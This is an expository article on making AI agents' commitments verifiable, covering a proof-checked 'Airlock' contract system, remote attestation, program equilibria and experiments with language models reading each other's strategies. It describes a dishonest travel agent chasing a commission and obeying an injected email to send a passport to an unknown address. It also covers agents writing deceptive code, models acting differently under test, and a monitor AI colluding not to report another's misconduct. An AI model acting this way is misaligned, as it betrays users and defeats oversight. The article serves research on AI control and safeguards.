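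3. To use a tool, such as the one for booking hotels, the agent submits a request and a proof. The proof must show that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the action, whatever the tool returns and whatever the agent can't see.
4. The Airlock itself generates the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the action goes ahead. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message.
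5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the deadline comes first, it refunds the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent that tries to book the Belvedere, a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. It requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the first answer stays on record. It then finds the Aurora, rated 8, and books a night there for 900 euros. Later it downloads an email telling it to send the passport to an unknown address, and tries to obey. The Airlock blocks this because the address isn't the consulate's, without having to recognise the email as an attack or the agent as dishonest.

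The agent can still choose how to spend the budget. A limit of 600 euros a night would also keep the total under 2,000, but it would rule out the Aurora. Under the contract, an agent that has spent 900 euros on the first night can spend 500 on each of the other two, as long as it proves each time that the total stays within the budget.

Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The agent finds the proof and can get help from any other program. The parties don't have to trust the agent or its helpers, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

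### Checking which software is running

The family needs evidence that the Airlock is the program it agreed to, not a version the agency has altered. Remote attestation can provide this using a processor with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor computes a short value, called a hash, from the program in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. Altering the program changes its hash, so the family compares the signed hash with that of the program it agreed to.

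The same method can identify an AI model. As Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain in *Conditional Recall*, users can check the hash of a model before sending it private information. The protection slows computation on Nvidia's Hopper chips by 7% at most. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing their timing and memory use. The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

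Sealed environments could make an AI agent's promise to forget information credible. People can hardly ever prove that they have kept such a promise. The buyer of an invention wants to inspect it before paying, but may no longer need to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun propose letting an AI agent inspect the invention inside a sealed environment, which deletes what the agent has learned if the buyer and seller don't reach a deal.

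### What the proofs leave open

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold from its start until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. They also prove that the Airlock pays the agency only if the agent has reached the goal, and that payment or termination begins by the deadline. These guarantees don't depend on the agent's motives, but do depend on several other assumptions.

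| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that an unrated hotel has an 8 |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone alters a request after the checker has approved it |
| The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do | A booking adds a fee that the description leaves out |
| The records match the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records show as reserved |
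| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds another way to reach the passport file |
| The conditions protect what the parties care about | The contract lets the agent book hotels in the wrong city |

Some of these assumptions depend on other people's promises. The budget is safe only if the payment company refuses charges above the limit the Airlock sets. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each assumption. The family no longer has to trust the agency's agent, but it still has to trust the payment company, the hotels and the maker of the chip.

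The last assumption is the hardest to check, because the system enforces a badly written contract as strictly as a good one. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could prove that every booking complied and still produce a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model that evaluates it.

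They suggest that other AI agents could help by drafting the conditions, explaining them in plain language and looking for outcomes that would satisfy the contract but disappoint the parties. This approach still needs testing, as does agents' ability to find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough for everyday use.

The system is also better at preventing actions than at making an agent act. If the agency's agent does nothing for 30 days, it breaks none of the conditions on its conduct. The family gets its 300 euros back but has no trip. A promise to act still needs an incentive, which here is the agency's fee.

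"I will roll" is a promise of this kind. But if B had to roll a digital die through the Airlock, the log would record whether B had rolled. B's pay could then depend on whether B rolled instead of on A's luck. Holding back 4 of B's wage would be enough, and an honest B would never lose it. Recording the action removes the extra cost that the die adds to an ordinary deposit.

### Programs that read each other

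The Airlock controls an agent from outside. Another approach lets each side read how the other will decide. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Take the payoffs from the experiment with GPT-5.2: 30 each for cooperating, 17 each for defecting, and 37 against nothing for a lone defector. Instead of choosing directly, each player submits a program that reads the other program and then chooses. Suppose both submit this one:

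*Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 30. A player who submits any other program gets at most 17, because the opponent's program then defects. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Unlike a cheap-talk message, the program determines the player's move.

The trust game is simpler, because only B has to make a promise. Suppose B submits the program that will decide whether to roll, and A reads it before deciding whether to go in. If the program always rolls, A goes in and both get 10 on average. If it never rolls, A stays out and B gets 5. A selfish B therefore submits the program that rolls.

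Requiring identical programs is fragile. Renaming a variable or adding a blank line doesn't change what a program does, but it makes its text differ from the other program's, so both defect. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce identical programs.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only when the other program is certain to do the same.

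Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed this in 2022 using Löb's theorem, which says that if you can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof, you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This meets the theorem's condition, so a proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

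Proofs about unfamiliar programs are much harder to find. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, and otherwise running its opponent and copying the result. If both players use this program with a probability of 5%, the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program to run cooperates, and each earlier one copies it. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 37 in 5% of cases and 17 in the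 rest, for an average of 18, compared with 30 from cooperating.

### Language models as readers and writers

Language models can write such programs and read their opponents'. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% when the researchers had also scrambled all the other names. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models probably do better.

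An accuracy of 88% would be good enough in the trust game. If half of all B programs roll, and A recognises both kinds equally well, A earns 8.8 on average by going in after a favourable reading. But the strategies in this test came from a public library and were written by people who weren't trying to fool a reader, whereas a dishonest B would try to.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. The agents revised their programs nine times after seeing their opponent's earlier code. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents were told to do so without deception, and deceptive agents were told to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead their opponents, but earned little more than them. In a simulation where successful types became more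 common, both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the plain payoff maximisers took over in a more complicated coin-collecting game.

These results are weak evidence that readable code itself produces cooperation. Each program played ten rounds, so it could cooperate simply by copying its partner's previous move. The programs also used their opponent's code most at the start and later relied more on the history of play.

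Glass tested a one-shot decision using strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. Each strategy was a short document explaining when to share a sum equally and when to take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and applied the first player's strategy to the second. Each of the nine strategies faced all nine, including itself. The winner, Mirror, shared only with strategies that would share with it, and eight of the nine did. Only one strategy shared with Selfish, which always took everything and came last. Generous, which always shared, came second to last because some strategies took advantage of it or punished it for sharing with selfish ones.

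Policies written in prose don't have to match exactly, since two documents can express the same policy in different words. But a reader can misunderstand prose, and an agent whose policy is mistaken for a selfish one loses a lot. Glass calculates that, with a sum of 60, receiving one share makes up for giving about five. A more basic limitation is that the experiment applied every document as written, whereas a company that publishes a policy for its agent may run the agent on a different one.

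### Why large models are harder to read

You can read a short program's rule in its code, but a large language model makes its choices using billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. Even with access to all the weights, nobody can currently work out whether the model will keep a particular promise. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's survey of how AI systems might make commitments to each other, compares this to a problem in biology, where researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm but still can't explain most of what they do.

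A could run a copy of B's model to see what it does. The copy would need the same prompt, tools and history as B, which B's principal may want to keep private. The result would also be an estimate, since a model can answer differently each time. And if the model can tell a test from a real deal, it may keep its promise only in the test.

The model that A inspects may not be the one that makes the decision. A principal could show A a dependable model and then run another, or add an instruction to maximise earnings. Remote attestation can prevent this if the signed hash covers the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software, and it can do so without revealing any of them to A. But the hash only identifies the agent, so A still needs evidence about how an agent with that hash behaves, such as test results from someone A trusts.

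Even complete access to an agent may not reveal what it has already done. Leskelä points out that an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection. An agent that promises to delete a customer's records, for example, may already have sent a copy elsewhere.

A more practical option is for the model to write a small program that carries out the promise. A shop's agent could promise a refund by writing one that pays the customer on Friday if the courier has scanned the returned parcel. The customer can read the program, or ask someone else to, and doesn't have to predict what the model will do. This works only if neither the agent nor the shop can cancel the program or empty the account it pays from. It also suits only promises with clear conditions. A promise to "find you the best hotel" would still depend on the model's judgement.

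Partial information about an agent can help too. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas in which programs had only partial information about their opponents, and found that programs cooperated more when they knew more. In practice, an agent might know only that another agent uses the same family of models, or be able to ask it questions without seeing its weights.

### Threats and collusion

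The same devices can make a threat credible. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a firm's customer data unless the firm pays. Publishing would bring the blackmailer no gain and added risk equivalent to losing 20, so a selfish blackmailer would give up if the firm refused. But suppose the blackmailer first puts 25 into a smart contract that returns the money only if the firm pays or the data appear online. If the firm refuses, the blackmailer now loses 20 by publishing and 25 by backing down, so the deposit makes the threat credible, just as B's deposit makes the promise to roll credible.

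Readable programs can support unfair demands as well. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that, in theory, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, one company could commit first to a program that defects 40% of the time against a program that always cooperates, and always defects against any other. The second company gets 18 on average by always cooperating and at most 17 by refusing, so it gives in, and the first gets 32.8 on average. But if both companies commit to this program, both always defect, and each gets 17 instead of the 30 it would get if both cooperated.

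Leskelä argues that commitments to cooperate may still be easier to make than threats, because verifying a commitment often takes effort from both sides. Someone who wants to trade has a reason to inspect the other agent's software, while the target of a threat may do better to ignore it, since an unverified threat is less convincing. Leskelä also notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

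The exceptions are simple automatic devices, which need little explanation and can do a lot of damage. Leskelä's example is the system that the Soviet Union is thought to have built to launch a nuclear counterattack with minimal human involvement. Such a device suits a destructive threat better than a trade agreement with many conditions. It is also inflexible, and unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused accidental nuclear launches.

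Credible promises between AI agents can also harm people who aren't party to them. Developers sometimes use one AI system to monitor another. If the two can make binding promises to each other, the monitor could promise not to report the other's misconduct in exchange for the same promise. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with this kind of collusion, and suggest that developers may need to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

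Ciliberto and colleagues also recognise that enforceable commitments can support threats and harmful cooperation. They suggest that some contracts should need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces them. An Airlock's operator can refuse a contract, but a smart contract on a public blockchain may have no operator who can refuse it.
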